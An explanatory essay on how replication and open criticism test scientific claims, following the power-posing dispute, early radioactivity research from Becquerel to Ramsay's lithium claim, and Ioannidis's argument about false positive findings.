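# Replication and criticism as checks on scientific claims, and what happens without them

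## What counts as replicating or contesting a scientific claim?

Scientists test each other's claims mainly through replication and criticism. Replicating a claim means testing it again with new data, and contesting it means arguing against it publicly, where its authors have to answer. Scientists also have lesser checks that need only the existing data. Different fields use different words for all of these, and it helps to follow a single finding through each of them.

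In 2010 the psychologists Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap published an experiment on "power posing". Forty-two people held either expansive or cramped postures, each for a minute. The researchers reported that the expansive group felt more powerful, took more risks with money, and had higher testosterone and lower cortisol, a hormone linked to stress. The idea spread far beyond psychology, and Cuddy's TED talk on it drew tens of millions of views, according to Fortune (2016).

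### One finding and four checks

A reproduction runs the original analysis again on the original data to see whether it gives the same numbers. It catches errors in arithmetic and code, but not a questionable choice of analysis, as Carney showed from her own paper. In a statement that Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author* reprints in full, she wrote that the usual test of the risk-taking result gave a p-value of .052 (roughly, a measure of how easily chance alone would produce such a result), while a less common test gave .05, the conventional limit. The authors reported the smaller figure. Anyone who followed the paper exactly would also have got .05 and seen no problem.

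A robustness check analyses the original data in other defensible ways to see whether the conclusion holds. Credé and Phillips (2017), in *Revisiting the Power Pose Effect*, did this for the power pose hormone results. They varied the rule for discarding extreme values, the definition of the outcome and the choice of control variables. Whether an effect on testosterone and cortisol appeared, and how large it was, depended heavily on these decisions. This does not refute the original finding, but it means the finding depended as much on the analysts' choices as on the data.

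A replication gathers new data. Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) put 200 people through a similar procedure, enough to give them a more than 95 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. A computer gave the instructions, so the experimenter did not know which posture each person was holding. People in expansive postures again reported feeling more powerful, by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. The other effects did not replicate. The differences in hormones and risk-taking were small enough that chance could explain them, and those in testosterone and risk-taking were slightly in the opposite direction to the original result.

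Contesting a claim means criticizing it openly, where critics are free to attack it and its authors must answer them. Carney, Cuddy and Yap responded to the failed replication by listing 33 published studies in which posture had some effect, and proposed that differences in procedure might explain the failure. Journals mostly publish successes, so 33 of them may mean very little. Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) analyzed the listed studies and concluded that the results looked just as they would if the average effect were zero.

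In September 2016, Carney posted a statement saying she no longer believed in the effect. In *The State of the Science*, Cuddy accepts that the hormone results did not replicate and does not dispute nine failed experiments on the gambling task. She maintains that posture does affect how powerful people feel, and cites a 2022 meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier work, that covered 88 studies and 9,779 participants. She is defending her own research, but her critics' data support her on this point. It is less clear how to interpret the feeling people report. Simmons and Simonsohn note that a person who has just slouched on instruction for two minutes can guess what answer the experimenter expects.

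### Close and conceptual replication

A close replication, often called "direct", keeps the procedure as near to the original as possible, while a conceptual replication keeps the hypothesis but deliberately changes the procedure. Ranehill and colleagues called their study a conceptual replication, but Simmons and Simonsohn treated it as the first attempt to follow the 2010 methods closely. Both labels are defensible, because Ranehill and colleagues kept the postures, the saliva samples and the gamble, but tripled the holding time, swapped a task about faces for a word puzzle and told participants more about the purpose of the study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* places the two kinds on a continuum, which seems right.

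Different kinds of replication check for different errors. Repeating a study with new people while keeping everything else the same tests whether the first sample was a fluke. Exact repetition is useless for detecting a faulty instrument, because a bad thermometer will give the same wrong temperature to anyone who borrows it. Several kinds of thermometer that agree on the boiling point of a liquid are much better evidence.

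Close and conceptual replications also differ in what a failure means. When a close replication with enough participants fails, the natural response is to doubt the original result. When a conceptual replication fails, defenders of the original result can blame whatever was changed, but when it succeeds, they can count it as support. A body of research made up only of conceptual replications can therefore grow for years without anyone running a test that could count against the original result. Power posing was in this position until 2015, if Simmons and Simonsohn are right that nobody had yet tried to repeat the original procedure closely.

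Inconsistent terminology makes all this harder to follow. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that some disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery used "replicability" for work that reuses the original authors' data and code, and "reproducibility" for work that starts afresh; computational scientists, economists and clinical researchers mostly do the reverse. The economist Michael Clemens counted more than 70 terms for replication and related concepts in the social sciences, according to Sense About Science USA's *What do we mean by “reproducibility”?*. Carney encountered this confusion when someone posted a dataset on power posing online as a replication; she wrote that it was merely a "re-analysis".

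The National Academies use "reproducibility" when the data and analysis are the same, and "replicability" when the data are new. Three papers published in *Nature* in 2026, which the Center for Open Science lists together, follow this usage and add robustness as a separate property. One of them, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), describes replicability as "independent evidence for previous claims" and reports such evidence for 55.1 per cent of the 274 claims tested.

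### Significance, power and false positives

Most of these verdicts depend on a statistical convention. Suppose someone suspects that a coin is biased and tosses it 20 times. A fair coin will give a split of 15 to 5 or worse, in either direction, about 4 times in 100. That figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is .05 or less, so 15 heads would count as evidence of bias but 14 would not. This convention limits how often researchers get a false positive, a result that reports an effect where there is none. They will wrongly call a fair coin biased no more than one time in twenty.

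If the coin really is biased and lands heads 60 per cent of the time, 20 tosses will expose the bias only about 13 times in 100, because a fair coin also often gives around 12 heads out of 20. The chance of detecting a real effect of a given size is called the test's statistical power. Here it is 13 per cent, and with 200 tosses it rises to nearly 80 per cent. Low power also leads to exaggerated estimates. The 20-toss test detects the bias towards heads only when at least 15 tosses land heads, so the estimated rate of heads is then at least 75 per cent, well above the true 60. (In rare cases the coin lands tails often enough to pass the test, and the result gets the direction of the bias wrong.) Small studies that reach significance tend to overstate their effects for the same reason.

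The one-in-twenty cap on false positives holds only if the researcher runs the test once, as planned. Carney recalled that her team had tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked the result along the way. "It seemed like saving money," she wrote. Each extra check makes a significant result by chance more likely, and statisticians now count this as p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses or stopping points until one of them gives a significant result. Ranehill and colleagues also added people after checking the results from their first 100, and reported this openly. Since extra checks mainly inflate positive findings, the result this puts in some doubt is the one on felt power.

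Selection can happen between studies as well as within them. A laboratory that runs five experiments and publishes only the one that worked hides evidence against its claim. Simmons and Simonsohn's method, the p-curve, works around this by examining how the significant p-values are distributed. When there is no effect, a p-value below .01 is exactly as likely as one between .04 and .05, so the published significant results should spread evenly across the range. When the effect is real and the studies are reasonably powerful, the results cluster at the low end. At 80 per cent power, about 72 per cent of the significant results fall below .01 and only 4 per cent above .04. The 33 studies yielded 24 usable significant results, a quarter of which lay between .04 and .05. Simmons and Simonsohn estimated the studies' average power at 5 per cent, the rate at which tests produce significant results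 when there is no effect, and could rule out anything above 14 per cent.

A p-curve cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, and this analysis covered only the studies that Carney's team had chosen to cite. In 2018, Cuddy and two colleagues replied with a p-curve of 55 studies that supported an effect on feelings of power. Critics then objected that this p-curve combined effects in opposite directions.

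### What peer review does

The journal articles on both sides of this dispute passed peer review. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, called referees, who advise on whether to publish it and what to change. They judge whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusion follows and whether the authors have missed a rival explanation. They rarely repeat the experiment and often do not rerun the analysis. The manuscript they read may also leave out failed experiments or extra looks at the data.

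Referees can be useful within those limits. One of the referees for Ranehill and colleagues suggested that three minutes of posing might have made people uncomfortable and so cancelled the effect. The authors reanalyzed their data with only the participants who had found the postures at least "somewhat comfortable", then with only those who had found them "quite comfortable", and got much the same result. Carney, whose own finding was at stake, also refereed the paper, signed her review and recommended publication.

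Peer review can also hinder replication. In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published Daryl Bem's experimental evidence for extrasensory perception after the standard review. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three independent replications then failed, and four journals, including the one that had published Bem, rejected them because replications were not original research. *PLoS ONE* published them in 2012. Similarly, Cuddy says the editor cut a second study of felt power from the 2010 paper as "just another replication".

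### Where the demand for checks came from

The expectation that others should be able to check an experiment developed well before modern refereeing. In the late 1650s Robert Hooke built a pump for Robert Boyle that drew the air out of a glass vessel. Hardly anyone else could afford such a machine, so Boyle performed his experiments in front of witnesses and published long descriptions of them, including the failures. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), argue that Boyle meant these descriptions to make distant readers witnesses of a kind.

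Witnesses could not settle every dispute. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens built his own pump and got a result that Boyle had not. When the pump removes the air around a tube of water standing in a basin, the water in the tube should drop because air no longer presses it up. Ordinary water dropped, but water that Huygens had first purged of dissolved air did not. Boyle and Hooke could not obtain this effect, and a leak in either pump might have explained the difference. They needed a good pump to find out whether the effect was real, but the obvious test of a good pump was whether it gave the right result. The sociologist Harry Collins later named this circle the experimenter's regress. In 1663 Huygens came to London, and Hooke produced the effect on the English pump under his guidance.

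The philosopher Karl Popper made reproducibility a rule, writing in 1959 that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science" (quoted in Pellizzari, Lohr and colleagues, 2017). If nobody can reproduce an effect, nobody can test it or tell it from a coincidence. The rule assumes, as the National Academies explain, that nature behaves consistently, so the same conditions should give the same result at another time and place.

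Scientists have not always followed Popper's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases from the historian Friedrich Steinle. In one, Otto von Guericke demonstrated a vacuum pump in Germany in the 1650s. The machine was expensive, and his description probably lacked the detail needed to rebuild it, yet nobody doubted his results, probably because so many people had watched him get them. In 1986, by contrast, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a material that conducted electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, which conflicted with accepted theory. Laboratories around the world repeated the result, and the two men won a Nobel Prize within about a year. Steinle concludes that how much a replication matters depends on the case, including existing theory and the researchers' credibility.

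In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton included criticism among four norms of science. He called this norm organised scepticism, meaning the "temporary suspension of judgment and the detached scrutiny of beliefs". It is organised in the sense that science as an institution requires claims to be examined, regardless of who made them or how much colleagues like that person. In practice, according to the National Academies, this means that any scientist competent to check a result has the standing to do so. Merton was describing an ideal, and later surveys suggest that scientists mostly share it but find that their careers reward something else.

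This tradition combines two ideas, and either could be true without the other. The first is that replication and open criticism make scientific claims trustworthy, so claims that survive them are right more often than claims that were never subjected to them. This would be wrong, or at least too strong, if repeated tests tend to share the original's mistakes. The second is that claims become unreliable without these checks, however able or honest the people who make them. Guericke's pump is a difficult case for the second idea, because he was right even though nobody repeated his experiments.

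## How were the early claims about radioactivity sorted into true and false?

Early research on radioactivity is a good case for weighing both ideas. Between 1896 and 1907, some of the best physicists and chemists in Europe made a series of claims about it, and several were wrong. Physicists now understand radioactivity as the break-up of unstable atoms, which emit radiation and turn into atoms of other elements. In 1896 nobody had such a theory, and most chemists believed that atoms could not change.

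Two of five early claims about radioactivity held up. Marie and Pierre Curie announced new elements in a uranium ore, and William Ramsay and Frederick Soddy reported that radium produces helium. The other three claims turned out to be wrong. Henri Becquerel reported that the rays from uranium behave like light, Marie Curie suggested that rays from space cause the uranium rays, and Ramsay later reported that a gas from radium turns copper into lithium.

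### Becquerel's light-like rays

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895, using glass tubes whose walls glowed as the rays came off. Physicists wondered whether other glowing substances also gave off penetrating rays. Becquerel was an expert on phosphorescence, the glow that some substances keep for a while after exposure to light, and he tried a uranium salt. *On the rays emitted by phosphorescence*, his report to the French Academy of Sciences on 24 February 1896, describes how he wrapped a photographic plate in two sheets of thick black paper, laid crystals of the salt on top and left everything in the sun for several hours. The outline of the crystals appeared on the plate, even with a pane of glass in between, so vapour from the warm crystals was not the cause.

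Two days later the weather turned cloudy, so Becquerel put his prepared plates away in a drawer with the crystals still on them. He developed them on 1 March, expecting faint images, but the images were strong. He then repeated the test in a darkroom, with the plate and crystals shut in a box inside another box, and got an image after five hours without sunlight. This result has held ever since. He wondered whether the crystals were giving off an invisible phosphorescence that outlasted the visible glow, but conceded that his experiments "do not warrant this conclusion".

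Becquerel was less careful in the notes that followed that spring, including *Sur quelques propriétés nouvelles des radiations invisibles émises par divers corps phosphorescents*. He reported that a metal mirror reflected the rays, glass refracted (bent) them and a tourmaline crystal polarised them, and that they weakened slowly in the dark and recovered after strong light. The historian Roberto de Andrade Martins, in *The guiding hypothesis of the Curies’ radioactivity research*, argues that Becquerel was seeing what he expected. Becquerel thought that uranium stored the energy of light and released it as waves beyond the ultraviolet, which ought to behave in all of these ways.

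Repeating an experiment did not keep Becquerel from error. Another French researcher, Niewenglowski, had reported penetrating rays from calcium sulphide, the glowing ingredient of luminous paint. Becquerel repeated the experiment and also got an image. A 1902 article, reprinted by Today in Science History, still called the demonstration "perfectly demonstrative". But calcium and sulphur are not radioactive, and later researchers could not reproduce the effect. Becquerel had used the same kind of photographic plate as Niewenglowski and expected the same result, so his repeat could easily have gone wrong in the same way.

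The claims about uranium then stood for nearly three years, mainly because very few people were working on the subject. Ernest Rutherford, a young New Zealand physicist at Cambridge, took them up. He had noticed that uranium rays and X-rays have almost identical effects on gases. Nobody had managed to refract or polarise X-rays, so he doubted that the two could differ so sharply in those respects. He reported his own attempt at Becquerel's tests in *Uranium Radiation and the Electrical Conduction Produced by It* (January 1899).

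To test for refraction, he cut a long narrow slit in a thick lead plate and laid the plate over a layer of uranium oxide, so that the rays came out in a thin line. He fixed small prisms of glass, aluminium and paraffin wax along the slit, with their edges just covering it, and held a photographic plate 5 millimetres away. After a week in a dark box, the photographic plate showed a single dark line. If the prisms had bent the rays, the line would have shifted or spread wherever a prism stood, but it did not. Slits of other sizes gave the same result.

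To test for polarisation, Rutherford closely copied Becquerel's arrangement. Tourmaline lets through only light that vibrates in one direction, so two crystals set at right angles, or "crossed", block it. Rutherford put uranium oxide in a hole in a lead plate and covered it with one tourmaline. He cut a second tourmaline in two and placed the halves on top, one crossed with the crystal below and the other not. Becquerel had found that the two halves of his photographic plate darkened unequally. Rutherford's photographic plate showed an evenly black circle after four days, and all his other attempts gave the same result.

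Two negative results do not by themselves outweigh two positive ones, since Rutherford's plates might have been worse. But he knew that vapours from nearby materials could fog the film during exposures that lasted days, so he surrounded the plate with lead, which hardly affects it. The two men also agreed about powdered glass. It is far less transparent to light than a clear pane, because every grain bends and scatters the light, but Becquerel had found that it let uranium rays through at least as well as solid glass did. He had admitted that this was hard to reconcile with refraction. Rutherford repeated the measurement and got the same result.

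The apparent reflection probably came from secondary radiation, which solids give off when penetrating rays strike them. Physicists who tried to reflect X-rays from metals detected returning rays, but these were less penetrating than the original beam, so the metal had transformed the rays instead of reflecting them. Because matter absorbs these secondary rays easily, they darken a photographic plate strongly. A metal mirror near a uranium salt will therefore add to the darkening, as reflection would, and the plate records only the total, so someone who expects reflection will think they have found it. Secondary rays from the edges of a piece of glass may also have passed for refraction, but they do not obviously explain the tourmaline results, which Rutherford did not explain either.

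Electrical measurements disproved the claim about fading. Uranium rays make air conduct electricity by splitting its molecules into charged particles, a process called ionisation. In Rutherford's version of the apparatus, powdered uranium lay on a zinc plate 20 centimetres square, with a second plate 4 centimetres away and 50 volts between them. The current through the air gave a measure of the rays' strength in minutes, whereas a photograph took days and gave only a shade of grey. Marie Curie began measuring uranium electrically in December 1897, for her doctorate. She found that its radiation did not weaken in darkness or strengthen under bright light. Martins (2003), in *As primeiras investigações de Marie Curie sobre elementos radioativos*, credits the electrical method with allowing her to separate radioactivity from several spurious effects that had been confused with it in photographic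 experiments.

Rutherford used the same method to find out whether uranium gives off one kind of radiation or several. He covered uranium oxide with sheets of aluminium foil, each 0.0005 centimetres thick. Over the first four sheets, the reading on his instrument dropped from 182 to 77, 33, 14.6 and 9.4. Eight more sheets reduced it only to 7. Uranium was evidently giving off at least two kinds of radiation, one that thin foil stops and another that passes through with little loss. He named them alpha and beta.

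In *Becquerel's experimental mistakes* (2021), Martins writes that other researchers gradually corrected Becquerel's errors, and that Becquerel later hid the errors or took credit for the corrections. A reader who relied on Becquerel's own later accounts would therefore underestimate how much other researchers had corrected.

### Rays from space

Curie's measurements did not explain where uranium got its energy, if it was not giving back stored sunlight. In a paper read to the Academy on 12 April 1898, she suggested that rays like X-rays, but far more penetrating, cross all of space. In her account, ordinary matter lets these rays pass, but heavy atoms such as uranium and thorium absorb them and give off the secondary radiation that instruments detect.

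There was decent evidence for this. Georges Sagnac, a friend of the Curies, was studying the secondary radiation that metals emit under X-rays, and heavy metals such as lead emitted the most. Uranium and thorium, the two heaviest elements known, were also by far the most active that Curie had found. Both the secondary radiation and the radiation from uranium and thorium were less penetrating than X-rays. Martins, who pieced the reasoning together from notebooks and later papers, thinks the Curies believed the conjecture from the start, although they seldom mentioned it in print.

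Two German physicists, Johann Elster and Hans Geitel, tested the conjecture that rays from space caused uranium's activity. Such rays would already have come through the whole atmosphere, which contains as much matter as about 10 metres of water. They could hardly pass through any thickness of matter without loss, so they should be weaker deep underground. Elster and Geitel measured a uranium sample at the surface and again in a pit about 850 metres deep, under roughly two hundred times as much matter as the atmosphere contains. The activity was the same. In the paper they submitted in September 1898, they called the conjecture "improbable to the highest degree" (Martins's translation).

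Curie cited the result in January 1899 and acknowledged the difficulty, but did not give up the idea. She may have reasoned that ordinary rock contains few heavy atoms and would absorb little of the radiation. The Curies then compared the activity of uranium at noon and at midnight, when any rays from the Sun would have to pass through the whole Earth to reach it. They found no difference. Martins fairly objects that this experiment could only have helped the conjecture. A difference would have confirmed it, but finding none ruled out only the Sun as the source.

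A more serious threat came in 1900, when the Curies found that beta rays carry a negative electric charge. X-rays carry none, so the finding seemed to break the analogy between radioactivity and secondary radiation. Pierre Curie and Sagnac went back to the secondary rays from metals and found that these do carry a charge, so the analogy held. Their result was correct, but it helped a wrong idea survive for three more years. In 1903, Pierre Curie and André Laborde measured the heat from radium at about 100 calories per gram per hour and still listed an outside source of energy as one possible explanation. In his Nobel lecture that year, Becquerel said that no experiment had yet confirmed or ruled out external radiation as the source.

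The experiment in the pit had not settled the matter because the conjecture never specified how penetrating the rays were, so its defenders could always claim they were more penetrating. Rutherford and Soddy finally displaced it with a better theory, that radioactive atoms break up and release energy of their own. This explained why some radioactive substances die away within minutes and why new ones appear in their place, and rays from space explained neither. Martins thinks that loyalty to the old conjecture slowed the Curies down in these years. He also thinks it contributed to their greatest success, because it encouraged them to treat radioactivity as a property of particular atoms, which they could then hunt for.

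### New elements in pitchblende

In her April 1898 paper, Curie reported that two uranium minerals, pitchblende and chalcolite, were much more active than pure uranium metal. This was unexpected because she had found that a substance's activity depends on how much uranium it contains. She suggested that the minerals contained an unknown and far more active element. In July the Curies announced the first candidate, polonium, and in December a second, radium.

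Rutherford had another explanation for the strength of the pitchblende in the Curies' July note on polonium. He had found that the current from a given weight of uranium depends largely on its surface area, since alpha rays cannot escape from deep inside a lump. When he dissolved a small crystal of uranium nitrate and let it dry as a thin film across a dish, the current was surprisingly large. In his 1899 paper he therefore suggested that the pitchblende's strength "may be partly due to the very fine state of division of the substance".

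This objection was useful because it involved a mechanism that Rutherford had measured and that others could rule out. Curie had already partly answered it by making chalcolite from pure chemicals and finding it no more active than other uranium salts. The natural mineral's extra activity therefore came from something missing from the artificial version. Purifying radium provided stronger evidence. When the Curies separated pitchblende chemically, much of the activity stayed with the barium. They turned this fraction into barium chloride and crystallised it repeatedly, keeping the most active crystals each time. Its activity rose to hundreds and then many thousands of times that of uranium, far more than fine grinding could explain.

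Two further kinds of evidence did not depend on measuring radioactivity. The first was spectra. Each element gives off light at its own characteristic wavelengths when heated or sparked, so its spectrum identifies it. Eugène Demarçay, a specialist in spectra, examined the active barium chloride and found a line that belonged to no known element. The line grew stronger as the samples became more active. The second kind of evidence was atomic weight. Barium's is about 137, and the average atomic weight of the metal in the Curies' material rose as they purified it. By 1902 Marie Curie had about a tenth of a gram of nearly pure radium chloride and obtained a value of 225 for radium, close to the modern 226. Polonium took longer to establish. Demarçay could find no new line in its spectrum, and its activity halves in less than five months, so it was hard to collect enough.

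In 1906 the physicist Lord Kelvin argued in letters to *The Times* that radium might not be an element. Chemists already knew that radium gave off helium, and Kelvin proposed that it was a compound of one lead atom and five helium atoms. Together these weigh about as much as one radium atom, and radium does end up as lead after releasing five helium atoms over a long chain of decays. But chemists can break up a compound or change how it behaves with heat and reagents, and nothing they did to radium changed its rate of decay. Radium also had its own spectrum and behaved like a heavier relative of barium.

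In 1910 Marie Curie and André Debierne isolated radium metal. They passed a current through a radium chloride solution into mercury, which took up the radium, and then boiled the mercury away. This left a white metal that blackened in air and reacted strongly with water. Most chemists had accepted radium as an element years earlier because of its spectrum and atomic weight.

### Helium from radium

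Ramsay was among the most eminent chemists of his day. He was the first to detect helium on Earth and had helped discover argon, neon, krypton and xenon. Uranium minerals often contain trapped helium, and Rutherford and Soddy had suspected that radioactive decay produces it. In 1903 Soddy joined Ramsay in London to look for helium produced by decay.

Ramsay and Soddy (1903), in *Experiments in Radioactivity, and the Production of Helium from Radium*, dissolved 20 milligrams of radium bromide, about three months old, in water and collected the gas that came off. They removed the hydrogen and oxygen that made up most of it with red-hot copper and a drying agent, then put the rest in a vacuum tube, where an electric discharge made it glow. At first carbon dioxide hid the light from the other gases. They froze most of it out with liquid air, and helium's yellow line appeared. It matched the line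 from a tube of known helium to within half an ångström, a very small fraction of its wavelength.

There was a real risk that old glassware in Ramsay's laboratory held helium from earlier work, so the two men rebuilt the apparatus from unused glass and repeated the experiment with 30 milligrams of older radium bromide lent by Rutherford. This time they saw almost all the helium lines. They also reported that they could not find the yellow line in the gas that the same solutions gave off over only four days. This would be expected if helium builds up inside the solid salt over months.

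Ramsay and Soddy then tried to watch helium form. Radium continuously gives off a radioactive gas, then called its "emanation" and now called radon. They collected as much as they could from 50 milligrams of radium bromide, froze it in a tube and washed away other gases with oxygen. At first they saw no helium in the tube. After four days, helium's spectral lines appeared. By the next day they could see yellow, green, blue and violet lines, and a second run gave the same results. This is much better evidence than finding helium in an old salt, because helium left over from an earlier experiment would have been there on the first day.

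James Dewar, Pierre Curie and the spectroscopist Henri Deslandres also saw helium's spectrum in gas from French radium in 1904. Soddy reports in the preface to *The Interpretation of Radium* that he later detected and measured the helium that uranium and thorium produce. Dewar measured how fast radium produces helium, and the rate agreed well with one that Rutherford calculated by counting alpha particles and assuming that each was a charged helium atom.

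This agreement still left open the possibility that each decaying atom released an alpha particle and a separate helium atom. In 1908 Rutherford and a colleague in Manchester ruled this out using a glass tube with a wall less than a hundredth of a millimetre thick, which fast alpha particles could pass through but ordinary gas could not. They filled the tube with emanation and surrounded it with an empty outer tube. After one day the outer tube contained no detectable helium, after two days helium's yellow spectral line was faintly visible, and after six days all the stronger lines were there.

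They then checked whether the helium could have come from somewhere else. Air leaking in would have brought in neon too, and they saw no neon. Helium might have seeped through the thin wall, so they filled the inner tube with ordinary helium, about ten times the volume of the emanation, and found no helium outside it after eight days. The bombardment might have released helium that was already in the outer glass, so they caught the alpha particles in lead foil instead. Foil that had been near the emanation gave off helium when they melted it, but fresh foil from the same supply did not.

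### Lithium from copper

In 1907 Ramsay reported that he had exposed solutions of copper salts to radium emanation and afterwards found traces of lithium, a much lighter element than copper. Similar solutions without emanation showed none. He concluded that the emanation had broken copper atoms down into lithium. Radium breaks up by itself whatever anyone does to it, but Ramsay was claiming to have made a stable element change.

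In December 1907, Scientific American's *New Experiments in Radio-Activity* called Ramsay one of the most skilful experimenters in chemistry and advised readers to consider anything he said with care. It also reported that there was too little of the lithium to weigh. Ramsay was cautious in print, describing the work as "merely a preliminary survey of the field to be explored".

Marie Curie and the Norwegian chemist Ellen Gleditsch repeated the experiment in platinum vessels instead of glass and found no lithium. According to Atomistry's *Transmutation of Copper into Lithium*, a chemistry reference page, they concluded that Ramsay's lithium had dissolved out of his glass. Edgar Perman sealed solid copper salts and gold chloride in quartz vessels, exposed them to radium bromide for four months, and also found no lithium.

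In Ramsay's control experiment, solutions kept in glass without emanation stayed free of lithium, but this could not rule out that the emanation had helped the solution to draw lithium out of the glass. Ramsay had some reason to suspect this, because he and Soddy had reported in 1903 that emanation could turn a glass tube violet in a single night. Using a platinum vessel addresses this objection, whereas further controls in glass would not.

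Gleditsch also looked for signs of the process in nature. If radioactivity turns copper into lithium, radioactive minerals might contain the two in a regular proportion. In pitchblende from Joachimsthal she found about 7,000 times as much copper as lithium, while in carnotite, another uranium ore, the ratio was only 5 to 1. One mineral, autunite, contained lithium but no copper. This is weaker evidence than the platinum vessels, since minerals can gain or lose either element in other ways, and Atomistry says only that her figures lend Ramsay no support. Rutherford thought that ordinary chemical methods could not detect such a change even if it happened. If he was right, Curie and Gleditsch had not ruled out the change, but Ramsay had no evidence for it.

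A few years later, Ramsay reported helium, neon and argon in old vacuum tubes and again suggested that one element had turned into another. *Rzekome odkrycie sztucznie wywołanej transmutacji pierwiastków przez W. Ramsay'a* ("The alleged discovery of artificially induced transmutation of the elements by W. Ramsay"), in the Polish journal *Wektor*, described how the physicist J. J. Thomson investigated. Thomson had reproduced the effect, also finding helium and neon in such tubes. He then ran a discharge through one tube for several hours every day. The amount of gas was the same for the first two days, then fell quickly and eventually dropped to nothing. When he fitted new electrodes, the gas came back. He concluded that it had been trapped in the metal all along. If the discharge had been creating the gas, the supply should not have run out.

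In both the helium and lithium experiments, Ramsay used much the same radioactive gas, looked for a trace of a light element with a spectroscope, and ran a control. Both claims were startling when he made them. In the helium work, however, he and Soddy had replaced the glassware themselves, had watched helium appear where there had been none, and had a theory that led others to measure how much there should be. Nobody had a comparable prediction for lithium, and the vessel that held the solution was a likely source of it. Ramsay's standing was, if anything, higher when he reported lithium in 1907 than when he reported helium in 1903, since he had won the Nobel Prize in between.

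### What the surviving claims had in common

For radium and helium, the effect remained after somebody removed the most likely source of error. Fine powder could explain a high reading on an electrical instrument, but not a new line in a spectrum. Helium still appeared when experimenters used new glass and lead foil, but the lithium disappeared when they used platinum. Simply repeating an experiment was much less useful, as Becquerel's success with calcium sulphide had shown.

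The signs of radium and helium also grew measurably. As the Curies purified radium, its activity, its spectral line and its atomic weight all increased together, and no single faulty instrument could have produced all three. Helium's spectral lines were absent at first and brightened over several days. By contrast, Becquerel's evidence for polarisation never went beyond a difference in shade on a photographic plate, and the lithium Ramsay reported was never enough to weigh. Other physicists had similar trouble at the limits of detection with N-rays, which a French physicist announced in 1903, and in a dispute between Cambridge and Vienna in the 1920s over counting faint flashes.

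Being able to share radioactive samples also helped researchers check claims. Most of Boyle's readers could not afford an air pump, but Rutherford could lend Ramsay and Soddy 30 milligrams of radium bromide, and chemists in several countries could look for helium in samples that Ramsay had never handled.

Plausibility was a poor guide to which claims were true. Curie's idea about rays from space fitted what physicists knew about X-rays rather well, but it was wrong. Changing one stable element into another sounded far-fetched in 1907, yet Rutherford announced in 1919 that he had done it by firing alpha particles into nitrogen and knocking out hydrogen nuclei. Ramsay had therefore been right that such a change was possible, although Curie and Gleditsch had still been right to reject his evidence.

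## How much should a repeated result change our minds?

Marie Curie and Ellen Gleditsch repeated Ramsay's experiment in platinum vessels and discredited his claim to have produced lithium. Becquerel repeated Niewenglowski's experiment and got a result that supported a false claim. How much a repeated result should change our minds depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand, how well the studies could detect a real effect, and whether the same mistake could have produced both results. A fairly simple calculation shows how these factors combine.

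### How many positive results are true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 80 per cent power, so they will detect 80 of the 100 real effects. They call a result positive if its p-value is .05 or less, so 5 per cent of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45, will also come out positive by chance. Of the 125 positive results, 80 are true, so the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are true, is 64 per cent.

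In this example, 36 per cent of the positive results are wrong, although the significance threshold is 5 per cent. The threshold means that 5 per cent of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45, test positive, and these 45 are among the 125 positive results that a reader of the literature mostly sees. Many readers assume instead that 5 per cent of positive results are wrong. Huber (2026), in *Estimating the historical minimum false‐positive risk of statistically significant reported outcomes*, counts this kind of confusion among the many misinterpretations of statistical tests.

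The physician and methodologist John Ioannidis made this reasoning famous. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, wrote R for the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, and α for the significance threshold. The positive predictive value (PPV) is then

PPV = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

In the example R is 100/900, or about 0.11, which gives 64 per cent again. A positive result is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than α. A field that tests unlikely hypotheses can therefore produce mostly false findings even if every study is honest and well run.

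Ioannidis illustrated this with a search for genes linked to schizophrenia. He supposed that researchers test 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia, in a study with 60 per cent power. The researchers would find about six of the ten, along with about 5,000 false positives. A variant that just passes the .05 threshold would have about a 0.12 per cent chance of being a real cause, which is 12 times its chance before the study but still very low.

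He then added bias, which he defined as the share, u, of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive, perhaps because they left out certain patients or changed the definition of the disease after seeing the data. Suppose u is 10 per cent in the example of 1,000 hypotheses. Two of the 20 real effects that the studies missed become positive findings, and so do about 86 of the 855 false hypotheses that had correctly come out negative. Only about 39 per cent of the positive results are true.

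Using his own guesses for these quantities, Ioannidis estimated that if a treatment has an even chance of working before it is tested, a positive result from a well-run, adequately powered randomised trial is true about 85 per cent of the time. For exploratory epidemiology, which looks for links between habits and diseases, he put the chance that a positive result is true at about 20 per cent, even when the studies are large. For searches through thousands of genes, he put it close to zero. He titled his paper "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" because he thought that most biomedical research starts from poor odds.

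### Is the title right?

The methodologists Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but denied that Ioannidis had proved that most published findings are false. One of their objections was that his model counts only whether a result is significant, so it treats a p-value of .001 the same as one of .049, though the first is much stronger evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between .01 and .05. This answers only part of the objection, since it implies that more than half were below .01.

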